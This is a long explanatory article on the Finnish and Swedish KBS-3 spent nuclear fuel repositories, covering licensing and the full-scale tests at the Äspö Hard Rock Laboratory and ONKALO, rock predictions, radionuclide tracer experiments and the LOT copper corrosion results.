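# Full-scale demonstration before licensing: the Äspö Hard Rock Laboratory and ONKALO

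## The disposal method, the two laboratories and the licences

On 22 October 2026 Finland's government licensed the waste company Posiva to run a repository for spent nuclear fuel on the island of Olkiluoto, where construction began 22 years earlier (eNCA, *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository*, 2026). No other country has granted such a licence. Posiva will seal the fuel from Finland's five reactors in copper canisters and bury them, surrounded by clay, more than 400 metres down in crystalline bedrock.

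Sweden developed the method and plans to use it too, at Forsmark on its Baltic coast. In both countries, engineers built parts of the repository underground at or near full scale and measured how they behaved before the authorities decided whether to allow the repository itself. Those tests lasted years, or at most a few decades, whereas the fuel needs isolating for about 100,000 years, the time its radiotoxicity takes to fall to roughly that of the natural uranium it came from.

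### KBS-3, barrier by barrier

Engineers call the method KBS-3, after the Swedish word for nuclear fuel safety (*kärnbränslesäkerhet*) and the third version of the design, which dates from 1983. Machines bore vertical deposition holes, about 8 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide, in the floors of tunnels. Each hole holds one canister, surrounded by a ring of compacted clay. Birgersson (2016), in *The barriers in the KBS-3 repository in Forsmark*, identifies the canister, the clay buffer and the rock as the three main barriers. The backfill and the plug keep those three working.

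The canister's outer shell is made of copper 5 centimetres thick, and its only function is to stay watertight. Nothing escapes while it does. Copper was chosen because it corrodes very slowly in water without oxygen, and groundwater at this depth contains none. Some air is trapped when workers close the tunnels, but minerals and microbes use up its oxygen. After that the main threat is sulphide, which occurs in groundwater in small amounts and corrodes copper. The shell has to last the full 100,000 years and preferably much longer. How slowly it corrodes became the main dispute in the Swedish licensing.

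The canister's copper shell is soft, so a cast-iron insert inside it carries the load. Groundwater at a depth of 450 metres exerts a pressure of about 4.5 megapascals (MPa), the swollen clay may add up to 15, and a future ice sheet nearly 3 kilometres thick would add about 26. In its 2011 application, SKB, the company responsible for disposal in Sweden, required the canister to withstand the total of roughly 45 MPa. The canister must also survive an earthquake that shifts the rock by 5 centimetres along a fracture through the deposition hole.

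**Buffer.** The buffer is made of bentonite, a clay whose mineral grains are stacks of very thin charged sheets. Water enters between the sheets and forces them apart. Because the hole confines the clay, it swells to fill every gap and then presses against the canister and rock. The pressure it exerts and the amount of water it lets through depend mostly on its dry density, the mass of dry clay per unit volume. SKB wants a hydraulic conductivity (the measure of how easily water passes) below 10⁻¹² metres per second. At that limit, if the water level drops one metre over every hundred metres of distance, water would move about 7 centimetres through the 35-centimetre-thick buffer in 100,000 years. Dissolved substances can therefore cross it only by diffusion, which keeps sulphide away from the copper and slows anything that leaks out. The clay should also be dense enough to suppress microbes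 but soft enough to cushion the canister when rock moves.

All this depends on the clay getting wet. Engineers install it partly saturated, and groundwater then saturates it fully, which may take a few decades in a wet hole and several thousand years in a very dry one. Meanwhile the fuel heats the clay, and the design keeps it below 100 °C so that the clay mineral does not change.

Clay backfill fills the tunnel above the deposition holes. It keeps the buffer in the holes from swelling up into the tunnel and losing density, and it stops the tunnel from becoming an easy path for water. A concrete plug closes the tunnel mouth and holds back the clay and water pressure while the main tunnel outside is still open. The plug is needed for about a century, until workers have filled the main tunnel and the clay there has swollen.

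The bedrock at Olkiluoto is 1.9 billion years old, and the elevator display at the repository level reads 433 metres, according to AFP's *In Finland, radioactive spent nuclear fuel soon to be buried underground* (2026). The rock has to keep people and ice away from the fuel, keep the water chemistry steady and oxygen-free, and let little water reach the canister holes. If a canister fails, the rock must also slow the leaked radioactive elements, many of which stick to mineral surfaces in the fractures. The companies can manufacture the other barriers to a specification, but with the rock they can only choose where to dig and reject bad spots.

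### What a safety case is

A safety case is the structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a repository will stay safe, including long after it closes. For the period after closure, the analysis goes roughly as follows. Analysts describe the starting state, meaning what the workers will have put in the ground and how well. They list the processes that can change it, from heat and corrosion to earthquakes and ice ages. They model each process that matters, using measured data, and run the models for several possible futures. They then estimate how much radioactivity would reach people and compare the result with a legal limit. In Sweden the limit is an annual risk of harm of one in a million for people in the most exposed group. With the regulator's conversion factor of 0.073 per sievert, this equals about 0.014 millisieverts a year, or around one per cent of the dose people receive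 from natural sources.

SKB's updated analysis (2023) has separate reports on the processes in the fuel and canister, in the clay and in the rock, followed by one report each on the models, the data and how radioactive substances travel. Its main conclusion is that a safe repository can be built at Forsmark. SKB revised the main report, *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022), as late as December 2025.

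Outsiders can check a safety case, but only as an argument. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency assembled an international team to review SKB's 2011 safety case. *The Post-closure Radiological Safety Case for a Spent Fuel Repository in Sweden* gives the team's consensus. The team read the main report and supporting documents, put written questions to SKB and visited the sites. SKB and the Swedish regulator could correct factual errors but had no say in the team's judgement.

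In one canister failure that SKB analysed, an ice sheet melts, and the meltwater seeps down and dilutes the salty groundwater. Bentonite loses its cohesion in very dilute water, so flow in a fracture can carry clay out of a hole. Water then reaches the copper directly, bringing more sulphide than diffusion would have allowed, and the copper shell corrodes through over some hundreds of thousands of years. Laboratory staff can study almost every step, such as how clay behaves in dilute water or copper in sulphide, in months or years. The whole sequence takes too long to observe, so SKB has to model it. SKB estimated in 2011 that, on average, fewer than one of about 6,000 canisters would fail in a million years. No test could confirm that figure directly, so its reliability depends on the models, the data and the completeness of the list of processes.

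### Three uses of a demonstration

A full-scale test can show that engineers can build part of a repository to specification. They lower clay blocks into a hole, cast a plug against wet rock or weld a copper lid, then measure whether the result is within tolerance. The results are evidence for the starting state assumed in the safety case's later calculations. They are good evidence for the holes the engineers filled, but they don't show whether crews will still do the work as well at the two-thousandth hole. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) puts the Finnish total at about 3,300 canisters, at a planned maximum of 60 a year.

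A test can also check a model of a process. Modellers predict, for instance, the temperature at a given point in the clay after two years, and instruments in the rock record what happens. The prediction has to come first, because a model adjusted after seeing the data will fit them, and the fit is then little evidence that the model is right. Even a match with an advance prediction covers only the conditions and years of the test. Two models of how clay takes up water may agree closely for a decade and differ by a thousand years on when the last dry patch fills.

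Geologists measure a site by mapping fractures, collecting water and recording rock stresses. This work needs no prediction or pass mark, although a bad enough number can rule out a hole or a whole tunnel. The results apply only to that site, so an inflow measured at Olkiluoto is of no use in a calculation about Forsmark. A working method for placing clay, however, may be usable at another site with small changes, as may a well-tested model once it is supplied with local data.

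Much confusion about these programmes comes from treating a test that served only one of these uses as if it had served several. Successfully placing a canister in its hole provides no evidence about corrosion. If a heated canister behaves as predicted for years in rock other than the repository's, the properties of the repository rock remain unmeasured.

### Äspö and ONKALO

Swedish underground research began in 1977 in a disused iron mine at Stripa, in central Sweden. Researchers from several countries tested heaters, clay and methods for mapping fractures there until 1992. Most of the tests were below full scale, and a century of mining had drained and disturbed the rock.

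SKB next wanted undisturbed rock, and in 1990 it began digging the Äspö Hard Rock Laboratory under an island north of Oskarshamn. The tunnel, finished in 1995, is 3.5 kilometres long and reaches a depth of about 500 metres, according to SKB's *Laboratories*. SKB never intended to put waste there. *The Äspö Hard Rock Laboratory*, also by SKB, describes the site as a dry run, with tunnels, holes, copper canisters, clay and machines, but no spent fuel. Researchers could therefore do things no one would do in a repository: drill through the rock wherever they liked, inject tracers, leave instruments and cables in the clay, and dig up a test after some years to see how it had changed. SKB opened a canister-welding laboratory in the same region in 1998, and since 2007 it has operated a hall at Äspö for testing the machines that handle the buffer.

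The drawback of Äspö is that its rock differs from the rock at the repository site. SKB chose Forsmark in 2009, after comparing it with Laxemar, an area close to Äspö. Tunnels and Tunnelling reported that long-term safety decided the choice, which SKB made after drilling 25 cored boreholes at Forsmark, most of them more than 500 metres deep. Forsmark lies some 350 kilometres to the north, and at repository depth its rock has far fewer water-bearing fractures than Äspö's. This is better for safety, but clay may take much longer to saturate there than it did in most of the Äspö tests. SKB could therefore use Äspö to show that things can be built and to test models of processes, but not to measure the repository site. Its knowledge of Forsmark at depth comes from boreholes and surveys.

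Posiva, by contrast, started ONKALO (the word means a cave or hollow) at Olkiluoto in 2004, after Finland had already picked the site, and designed the tunnel to become part of the repository if the rock proved good enough. The deposition tunnels now branch off from it. Measurements of inflow and rock stress in ONKALO can be used directly in the Finnish safety case, and trial deposition holes are in the same rock as the real ones. But a research tunnel drains water, lets in air and leaves cement behind in rock that must stay undisturbed, so Posiva had to limit experiments that could be done freely at Äspö. Finland also had less need to repeat the early work, since Posiva had taken part in Äspö experiments for years.

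SKB ended its research programme in the Äspö tunnel in 2025, though according to SKB the machine-testing hall was still in use in early 2026. Until tunnels at Forsmark reach repository depth, SKB has no underground research programme of its own for new full-scale tests. Until then, any unexpected question late in the Swedish review will have to be settled with old data, surface laboratories or work abroad.

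### The licensing steps

In Finland the government decides on the licence, and it needs a favourable opinion from the radiation safety regulator, STUK. In Sweden a court examined the application under the Environmental Code, and the regulator SSM examined it under the nuclear law. The municipality of Östhammar, where Forsmark lies, held a veto but voted in favour. SSM had already given a favourable opinion before that vote, according to SKB's *Historic decision*.

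| Date | Step | Demonstrations finished | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finland** | | | |
| 2000–2001 | Government, then parliament, approve disposal at Olkiluoto in principle | Stripa tests; digging of Äspö and its predictions | Anything at repository depth in Olkiluoto |
| November 2015 | Government grants the construction licence | ONKALO dug to repository depth; trial deposition holes | Pressure test of the plug; full-scale system test |
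| December 2021 | Posiva applies for the operating licence | Pressure test of the plug | Full-scale system test (running since 2018); trial run |
| August–October 2026 | STUK finds the requirements met; government grants the licence | Trial run in the encapsulation plant | Last commissioning tests |
| **Sweden** | | | |
| March 2011 | SKB applies for Forsmark | Äspö predictions; retrieval of a test canister | Long heated tests at Äspö; full-scale plug test |
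| January 2018 | SSM supports the application; the court wants more evidence on copper | Full-scale plug test | 20-year test of clay and copper |
| October 2020 to January 2022 | Östhammar consents; government approves | 20-year test (lifted in 2019) | Any measurement from tunnels at Forsmark |
| Autumn 2024 to January 2025 | Environmental permit; ground broken | Most of the Äspö programme | The same |
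| Mid-2030s (planned) | Trial operation | | Swedish trial run |

Tu.no's *Snart klar* (2026) reports that the Finnish trial run lasted from August 2024 to January 2025. The council papers in Östhammars kommun's *Kallelse och ärendelista kommunfullmäktige 13 oktober 2020* (2020) report that the court attached conditions concerning the copper canister's protective ability and that SKB responded in April 2019. That autumn, SKB retrieved a long-running clay test that also contained copper, according to the same papers. The permit date comes from SKB's *Construction begins on Swedish Spent Fuel Repository*.

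Both companies applied for licences before all their tests had ended. Posiva applied to operate three years into its system test, and SKB applied to build before it had tried a full-scale plug. Whether that was reasonable depends on what the unfinished test was for. Engineers can redesign a plug that leaks in a trial before anyone needs one, so an unfinished test of a construction method does little harm at the construction stage. An unfinished test of copper corrosion is more serious, because a bad result would undermine the whole design, and the Swedish court insisted on more evidence about corrosion.

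Licensing in steps also lets the regulators refuse permission at a later stage. SSM must approve a safety report before SKB may start tunnelling, according to NEI Magazine's *Construction of Sweden's used fuel repository begins*. SKB's *Uncertainty concerning the continued interim storage facility and final repository process* adds that SSM must also approve an updated report before trial operation and another before regular operation. STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the Finnish project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). STUK still has to inspect the plant before the first canister is placed underground, and Posiva has given no date for that.

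## Äspö: predicting the rock before digging

Tunnelling under every candidate site would cost too much, so SKB had to choose the repository site using surface surveys and boreholes. At Äspö, the company could test how reliable those methods were. From 1986 to 1990, geologists mapped the island, surveyed it from the air, drilled boreholes and pumped water out of them. They then recorded their predictions for a tunnel, and over the next five years SKB dug it and compared the predictions with what it found.

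*Äspö Hard Rock Laboratory*, by Wikberg, Gustafson and colleagues, described the model of the island behind the predictions, and a companion volume set out the predictions. In *Äspö HRL*, Rhén, Bäckblom and colleagues (1997) concluded that the tunnel had basically confirmed the models. Four of the five people who wrote the predictions also wrote that conclusion, which is a good reason to look at the figures.

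| Property | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture zones wider than 5 m | Position and direction of each | All present except one "possible" near-horizontal zone; no new ones in the target volume |
| Tilt of fracture zone NE-2 | 75° to the north | 70–80° to the south |
| Share of poor-quality rock along the tunnel | 8% | 4% |
| Largest horizontal stress divided by vertical stress | 1.6–1.9 | 2.9 on average |
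| Water entering the tunnel, 700–2,875 m from its mouth | 31–34 litres per second | 28.7 |
| Water entering the part of that stretch under the sea | 14–15 litres per second | 20.2 |
| Average conductivity of six 50 m blocks of rock | A range for each | Two of the six within range |
| Depth of fresh water under the island | About 200 m | About 250 m |

### Where the predictions held and where they failed

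SKB predicted the largest structures best. The tunnel met NE-1, the fracture zone that matters most for water, almost exactly where SKB's geologists had expected it. They got the tilt of NE-2 wrong because they thought the zone unimportant and spent little effort on it. They had graded each zone as certain, probable or possible, and the only major zone not found in the tunnel was one they had graded as possible.

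Predictions were less accurate for smaller features. The geologists knew that swarms of steep, water-bearing fractures crossed the island, and roughly how many, but couldn't say where a given swarm would lie at depth. They got the directions of small fractures about right but their lengths and spacing wrong. They estimated the proportions of the main rock types well but couldn't predict where the narrow dikes of fine-grained granite would be, which matter because that rock breaks up and leaks more than the rest.

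The stress prediction was far off. SKB had measured stress in only three boreholes from the surface, partly with a different method from the one it later used in the tunnel, and Rhén and colleagues suspect that both facts contributed to the error. The engineers correctly expected no rock bursts (sudden violent breaks in the tunnel wall), but they relied mostly on practical experience in Sweden and elsewhere, and stresses at Äspö were too low to test the models of tunnel stability properly.

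The predicted total inflow was close to the measured one, but this seems partly due to two errors that cancelled out. SKB measured a third more water than expected in the stretch under the sea. Subtracting that stretch from the total leaves about 8.5 litres per second under the island, where the model predicted 17 to 19. The subtraction is rough because the measurements come from different dates. Inflow also depends largely on grouting, in which crews inject cement into wet fractures, and the modellers had assumed that crews would hold each fracture zone to about 3 litres per second.

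The fall in groundwater levels around the tunnel supports that reading. When the tunnel had reached a depth of about 400 metres, the 1990 model's predictions differed from the measured levels by 11 to 17 metres on average, depending on the resistance assumed around the tunnel. Using the measured inflow in the same model should have improved the match, but the average error rose to 26 metres. It fell to 11 metres after the modellers updated the water-bearing zones, adding one beside the shaft that the 1990 model had missed. Removing the near-horizontal zone that did not exist reduced it to just under 10 metres. These last two errors come from models adjusted after the measurements were made, so they are weaker evidence of predictive accuracy than the original 11 to 17 metres.

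Many measurements of the groundwater chemistry fell outside the predicted ranges, which the chemists had set by judgement, allowing for measurement error but not for natural variation. When they reworked the same early data with the variation included, most results fell inside. However, some ranges became so wide that Rhén and colleagues questioned whether the predictions still meant anything, and they advise against predicting the chemistry of an exact spot. Sulphate and bicarbonate stayed outside even the wider ranges because of bacteria, which the purely statistical 1990 model did not include. The bacteria fed on organic matter that seawater had carried into the rock through the seabed, and bicarbonate rose to between 500 and 1,000 milligrams per litre. Bacteria help a repository by using up oxygen, but some also harm it by turning sulphate into sulphide, which corrodes copper.

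The flow model correctly predicted that the tunnel would draw deep salt water upwards. Before the tunnel was dug, water with 17 grams of salt per litre lay 700 to 800 metres down. Afterwards, boreholes drilled from the tunnel reached it at about 360 metres.

### Why a single hole is hard to predict

The safety case depends on how much water reaches each deposition hole, and the Äspö predictions failed at close to that scale. Water in crystalline rock moves almost entirely through fractures, and a few fractures carry most of it. For an idealised fracture with smooth, parallel walls, the transmissivity T (the flow through each metre of its width under a unit hydraulic gradient) is T = ρgb³/12μ, where b is the opening, ρ and μ are the density and viscosity of water, and g is gravitational acceleration. Closing a fracture from 0.1 to 0.05 millimetres therefore cuts the flow to an eighth. Real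 fractures are rough and partly filled with minerals, so the opening varies within each one.

SKB measured the rock's hydraulic conductivity by sealing off 3-metre lengths of borehole and injecting water into each for about ten minutes, roughly 1,200 times. On southern Äspö the typical conductivity was 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second. About two-thirds of the results lay between 8 × 10⁻¹² and 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, so neighbouring sections could differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The result also depends on the length of hole tested, because a longer section is more likely to include one of the rare good conductors, which then largely determines the result. A value from a 100-metre section is therefore of little use for predicting the conductivity around a hole 8 metres deep.

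For its 1990 predictions, SKB modelled the rock as a continuum, using a grid of porous blocks with randomly assigned conductivities. The large fracture zones cut through the grid as planes with known positions. This model is good enough to predict water pressures across an island, where the large zones control the pattern. It can't predict whether a particular hole will be wet, because the grid contains no individual small fractures.

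A fracture network model represents individual fractures. The modeller starts with statistics from boreholes and tunnel walls on the fractures' orientation and size, their area per cubic metre of rock, and how their transmissivity varies. A computer places simulated fractures at random in a block of rock to match those statistics, then removes any with no connected path to the block's edges or to a hole drilled into it. It calculates the water pressure wherever two fractures cross, requiring that as much water leaves each crossing as enters it, and adds up the flow into the hole. Many networks would fit the same statistics, so the modeller generates a large number of them to estimate the range of possible inflows and their probabilities, including the probability of a dry hole. If geologists know where a real fracture is, the modeller can include it at its actual position in every network.

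Fracture size is the weak input to a fracture network model, because it is hard to measure. A borehole shows where a fracture crosses it but not how far the fracture extends, and a tunnel wall shows only a line that often runs off the edge. Yet size determines whether fractures meet. A few large ones can carry water through a block in which thousands of small ones don't connect. Mappers also struggle to tell the fractures that carry water from those that don't. The first attempt to calculate the conductivity of the 50-metre blocks at Äspö with such a model failed because the answer depended heavily on the pressures that the modellers imposed at the edges. A second attempt, in 1995, suggested that the conducting fractures connect poorly, and that blocks become less permeable once they are larger than the well-connected clusters.

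Cores from southern Äspö contain about 3.4 fractures per metre, so an 8-metre hole would cross about 27. Only a few of them would carry water, and all the inflow would depend on which ones.

### Following radionuclides through the rock

Fractures are also the route radioactive substances would take from a leaking canister. Sorption, or sticking to mineral surfaces, slows them. Many also diffuse out of the moving water into the still water in the tiny pores of the surrounding rock, and this matrix diffusion delays them further.

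In 1992 SKB formed an international task force to model flow and transport at Äspö, with organisations from Finland, France, Japan and Britain. Every team receives the same data, so differences between their results show how much depends on the modeller. Eleven groups began with LPT-2, a long pumping test from 1990–1991 in which researchers also released tracers, substances whose arrival they could measure. All the models reproduced the fall in water pressure, but most had the tracers arriving too early. Adjusting the models fixed that, but none came out best, so the test did not show which of the competing ideas about the rock was right. *Task force on modelling of groundwater flow and transport of solutes* (Rhén and Smellie, 2003) summarises a later task in which teams modelled groundwater flow and chemistry together. The chemistry gives an independent check on the modelled flow, because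 the mixture of rainwater, seawater, glacial meltwater and old brine at a given spot depends on where the water came from.

The Tracer Retention Understanding Experiments, known as TRUE, began in the mid-1990s and first studied a single fracture about 400 metres down. Researchers drilled several boreholes through it, pumped water out of one and injected tracers into another about 5 metres away. Some tracers travel with the water, while others, such as radioactive sodium, strontium and caesium, also stick to the rock. The tracers arrived in the expected order, with caesium far behind sodium, but the fracture held the sticking tracers back more strongly than modellers had expected from laboratory tests on intact rock. A second stage extended the work to networks of fractures over tens of metres.

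The modellers could explain the extra delay by altered, more porous rock along the fracture, by crushed clay-like material inside it, or by water touching more of the fracture surface than they had assumed. Arrival times alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In the standard theory, the time for half the tracer to arrive increases by about (F × M)². F is the fracture surface that the water touches, divided by the flow. M is √(D(φ + ρK)), where D is the rate of diffusion into the rock, φ its porosity, ρ its density and K the strength of sorption. The delay depends only on the product of F and M, so ten times more contact surface has the same effect as a tenfold increase in M. The distinction matters for the safety case, which has to apply the rock's properties at the very slow flows of an undisturbed repository, where F is quite different.

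The long-term sorption and diffusion test, LTDE-SD, avoided this problem by removing the flow through the fracture. At a depth of about 410 metres, drillers took a wide borehole just past a natural fracture, leaving a stub of rock with the fracture surface on its end. They meant the stub to be 5 centimetres long, but they drilled too far and left one of 16 centimetres. They then bored a narrow hole through the stub into the fresh rock behind it. From September 2006, the researchers circulated artificial groundwater containing 22 radionuclides over the fracture surface and the fresh rock for 198 days. Afterwards they drilled out the whole block, cut small cores from it and sliced them to measure how deep each radionuclide had gone.

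A substance that sticks strongly to rock should penetrate it very little, but the first measurements showed small amounts of several such substances centimetres into the rock. Soler, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling of the LTDE-SD radionuclide diffusion experiment in crystalline rock*, report how ten teams tried to explain this. While the teams were working, someone noticed radioactivity in a core cut from rock outside the stub that the tracer solution had never touched. The sawing liquid and the crushing of samples had spread contamination from one sample to the next. Correcting for this removed most of the unexpected traces, but the deep profiles of sodium and chloride, which stick weakly or not at all, remained.

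Some teams had already built explanations for the false traces into their models. In one model, tracers travelled along centimetre-scale fractures filled with quartz, which does not hold on to them. Such fractures may well exist, and the sodium results are some evidence for them, but for the strongly sticking tracers the model was mostly fitted to a laboratory error. A model with that much freedom will fit almost any profile, so its fit to an accurate one is less impressive.

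The teams disagreed widely even where the data were sound. For sodium deep in the rock, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency and the German research organisation GRS used diffusion coefficients of the order of 10⁻¹² square metres per second, the Technical University of Liberec used about 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹, and one run by the Czech company Progeo used 10⁻⁷. Sodium diffuses more slowly than that even in open water, so the last value can't be literally right, yet the curve matched the measurements. The teams also disagreed about the few millimetres of damaged rock next to the surface. The Japanese team made this layer more porous than the rock behind it, reasoning that damage had loosened the grains, while the German team made it less porous, perhaps because fine debris had clogged it. Soler and colleagues found that both versions fitted the profiles.

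The teams disagreed on how long the experiment had lasted. The researchers sliced the cores 240 to 290 days after the 198-day circulation stopped. If the rock stayed wet, the tracers kept moving and may have ended up about 57 per cent deeper than when circulation stopped, but several teams modelled only the circulation period. A tally by the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm accounted for over 95 per cent of the sodium and chloride and about 80 per cent of the barium, caesium and radium, but less than half of the cobalt, nickel, cadmium and gadolinium.

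The teams mostly fitted their models to known results. The Japanese team came closest to predicting, by scaling up laboratory values, but it too took porosities and diffusion rates from the measured profiles. The experiment shows that weakly sticking substances move centimetres into granite-like rock within months, so the rock's pores are connected, as the safety case assumes. It is a much poorer source of values for the long-term calculation. With a diffusion coefficient of 10⁻¹² m²/s, a tracer spreads about 4 millimetres in 198 days and nearly 2 metres in 100,000 years. LTDE-SD therefore mostly measured what happened in or near the damaged layer, while over the long term most of the diffusion would take place in the intact rock behind it.

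### How wet will a borehole be?

The wetting of the clay matters from the day the canister is installed, while diffusion into rock matters only after a leak. The Bentonite Rock Interaction Experiment (BRIE) directly tested predictions of this wetting. Researchers drilled vertical holes in the floor of a tunnel 417 metres down, widened two of them to 30 centimetres and filled those two with compacted bentonite and sensors. The groundwater task force and a sister group on engineered barriers shared the modelling, which was called Task 8.

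The teams first had data on the large fracture zones and statistics on the smaller fractures, from which they had to predict how much water would enter an empty hole and how fast clay in it would take up water. According to SKB, they then repeated the work with the measured inflows, the positions of the fractures in the two holes and the locations of the sensors. An error that disappears in the second round came from not knowing the local rock, while one that remains suggests a problem with the model of the clay or of the contact between clay and rock.

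Dry bentonite draws in water much more strongly than groundwater pressure pushes it, so in tight rock the water supply limits how fast the clay wets. The clay wets quickly and swells where it meets a fracture, and water must then pass through this almost watertight clay to reach the rest. *Modeling early in situ wetting of a compacted bentonite buffer* (2016) compared simulations with the BRIE measurements and found that the distribution of inflow over the wall of the hole affects wetting more than the total inflow does. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's fracture network model, published by SKB (2023), starts from the same idea, that a few separate fractures supply the water and the clay therefore wets unevenly.

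Choosing deposition holes is difficult because total inflow, which is easy to measure, does not determine how long the clay takes to saturate. Two holes can take in the same amount of water, one through a single fracture near the bottom and the other through many small ones, but parts of the clay in the first will stay dry for much longer. To predict the time to full saturation, a company also needs a model of where the water enters.

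Eleven teams took part in Task 8, and they represented the rock and the clay in different ways. Comparing their models exposes uncertainty that a single team would miss, because varying the numbers inside one model doesn't show what the model leaves out. BRIE's holes were about a sixth as wide as a real deposition hole and contained no hot canister, so it did not test the wetting of a full-size, heated buffer.

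### From Äspö to another site

The tunnel under the sea gives the best evidence on how well predictions apply beyond the rock they are based on, since SKB had done very few tests there and used results from the island instead. The rock turned out to be much more fractured. After construction, SKB estimated its typical conductivity at about a thousand times that of southern Äspö, though some of the difference comes from testing longer sections. If a prediction fails a short way along the same tunnel, nobody should apply one made at Äspö to Forsmark. Rhén and colleagues also urge caution wherever the geology may differ from that of the rock investigated.

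Trends found at one site also don't reliably hold at another. At four other Swedish study sites, the top 100 to 200 metres of rock were far more permeable than the rock below. At Äspö, the boreholes showed no clear decrease in permeability down to about 500 metres. Anyone who assumed the usual pattern would have expected much less permeable rock at repository depth than the tunnel passed through.

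The experience of investigating Äspö carries over to other sites. SKB learned that drilling water spoils early chemical samples, that tests for geology, water and chemistry belong in the same boreholes, and that borehole cameras are the better way to determine the direction of fractures. It also learned that surface investigations can justify some confidence that no major fracture zone crosses a given volume of rock, but very little confidence in a predicted inflow to a hole that no one has bored. Because Äspö has complex rock and plenty of water, the same methods would plausibly do at least as well at predicting large zones at a simpler site. They may do worse at predicting single holes there, because in rock with few conducting fractures each borehole meets fewer of them, which leaves less data for the statistics used in a network model.

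One success is also weak evidence of how often the method succeeds. The geologists at Äspö had studied a small island closely, and the tunnel tested their predictions only for the rock it passed through or near. Posiva has since made and checked predictions of its own while digging ONKALO.

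## Copper corrosion tests at Äspö and the Swedish licence

The Äspö experiment that caused the most trouble in the Swedish licensing was designed to test how years of heat would change bentonite clay. In the late 1990s SKB packed heated copper pipes in the clay and lowered them into narrow boreholes about 450 metres down. When SKB lifted two of the pipes in 2019, after 20 years, the government was deciding whether to approve the repository, and a court had asked for better evidence about copper. The corroded pipes therefore became evidence on copper corrosion.

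### How copper might corrode underground

Copper reacts with oxygen to form a reddish oxide, cuprite: 4Cu + O₂ → 2Cu₂O. Each oxygen molecule uses up four copper atoms, so the maximum corrosion can be calculated from the amount of air left behind. For a real canister it is about 0.5 millimetres, or one per cent of the shell's thickness, according to *Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens granskning av SKB:s analys och rapportering av kopparkorrosionsresultat* (2021), a review of the experiment by the Swedish regulator, SSM. Some of the copper first turns into copper(II), a more oxidised form that sticks to the clay and can later corrode fresh metal. Corrosion can therefore continue for a while after the oxygen is gone, but the maximum stays the same because the calculation already includes the oxygen that formed the copper(II).

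Groundwater keeps bringing more sulphide, so it does not run out in the same way. Sulphide turns copper into copper sulphide and releases hydrogen: 2Cu + HS⁻ + H⁺ → Cu₂S + H₂. The copper sulphide film is porous and does not protect the metal, so the corrosion rate depends on how fast sulphide gets through the clay. The sulphide concentration in the water around the Äspö test was below a millionth of a mole per litre. Sulphide can also convert existing cuprite into copper sulphide without consuming any more metal, so copper sulphide on a surface doesn't prove that sulphide has corroded the copper.

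The third reaction is disputed because it needs neither oxygen nor sulphide. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion researcher at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm, reported that copper in pure water gave off hydrogen. Hultquist, Peter Szakálos and colleagues later measured small amounts of hydrogen from copper in oxygen-free water, and proposed that the copper was reacting with the water itself: Cu + H₂O → CuOH + ½H₂. According to standard thermodynamic data, such a reaction stops once a minute trace of hydrogen has built up. The KTH researchers put the stopping point far higher, at about one millibar of hydrogen. If they are right, copper in a repository below the water table, where water is always available, would keep corroding for as long as the hydrogen could escape.

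SSM finds no good reason to set aside the standard data. It argues that if solid CuOH mattered, corrosion scientists would have found it long ago. It adds that even if the reaction exists, it matters little, because its driving force in a repository would be extremely small and the clay would slow everything that moves to or from the copper.

### Seven parcels in the rock

The experiment is called the Long Term Test of Buffer Materials, or LOT. SKB stacked 38 rings of bentonite around a copper pipe in each of the seven test parcels. The pipe was 4.7 metres long and 11 centimetres wide, with an electric heater in the lower half. The clay was about 9 centimetres thick, compared with 35 in a real deposition hole. Three parcels, labelled S for standard, ran at up to 90 °C. The other four, labelled A for adverse, ran at 120 to 150 °C to speed up the reactions. The rock there was rather dry, so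 SKB piped in groundwater from a nearby borehole through titanium tubes.

SKB also weighed four small copper plates, called coupons, and embedded them in the clay of each parcel. The coupons give the most accurate measurements. Johansson, Svensson and colleagues (2020), in *Corrosion of copper after 20 years exposure in the bentonite field tests*, reported on the two 20-year parcels, S2 and A3, and compared them with the earlier ones. The losses in the table are in micrometres (µm), or thousandths of a millimetre.

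| Parcel | Highest temperature | Years in the rock | Lifted | Loss from coupons | Loss from hottest part of pipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 90 °C | 1.4 | 1998 | 3.7–4.8 (S1 and A0 together) | Not measured |
| A1 | 130 °C | 1.3 | 1998 | – | Not measured |
| A0 | 150 °C | 1.9 | 2001 | See S1 | Not measured |
| A2 | 120–150 °C | 6.1 | 2006 | 1.5–2.5 | Up to 9.6 |
| S2 | 90 °C | 20 | 2019 | 1.0 on average | 3.9–4.8 |
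| A3 | 120–150 °C | 20 | 2019 | 1.1 on average | 8.9–13.8 |
| S3 | 90 °C | Since 1999 | Planned for 2023 | – | – |

According to the external review that SSM (2021) commissioned, SKB originally planned to lift S2 and A3 after five years but extended the test to 20 as the licensing was delayed. The extension meant that the results arrived at the most sensitive point in the licensing.

### What came out

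A laboratory measures the loss from a coupon by dissolving the corrosion products in acid and weighing the remaining metal. One micrometre off a coupon of this size is about 18 milligrams out of 12 grams. The pipes were too big for this, so SKB cut the surrounding clay into rings, measured how much copper had moved into each, and calculated the corrosion depth from those amounts. This method is not standard, but when SKB tried it on clay next to the coupons, the result roughly agreed with the weighing.

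The pipes corroded more where they were hotter. The coolest parts, at 20 to 40 °C, lost 0.2 to 0.6 µm, and the loss roughly doubled with every 16 °C rise. Temperature made almost no difference to the coupons, which sat higher up in the clay at about 20 to 60 °C.

The corroded layer was mostly cuprite. The laboratory also found small amounts of copper sulphide, mainly in the outer part of the layer, and a blue-green copper(II) compound under the plates welded to the bottom of the pipes. Coupons from the short tests had also carried blue-green deposits, but coupons from the 20-year parcels had none. Johansson and colleagues took this to mean that corrosion by oxygen had ended years before and that sulphide was slowly converting the oxide left behind.

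LOT provides much less information about pitting, in which corrosion eats into one spot much faster than the rest. The deepest defect on a cleaned coupon was 57 µm, and the deepest in the pipe sections was about 25 µm. But nobody had mapped the surfaces in 1999, and coupons kept on a dry shelf for the 20 years had defects up to about 30 µm deep. Freshly polished copper in another study had defects about 60 µm deep. Cutting and polishing could therefore have caused many of the pits, perhaps most.

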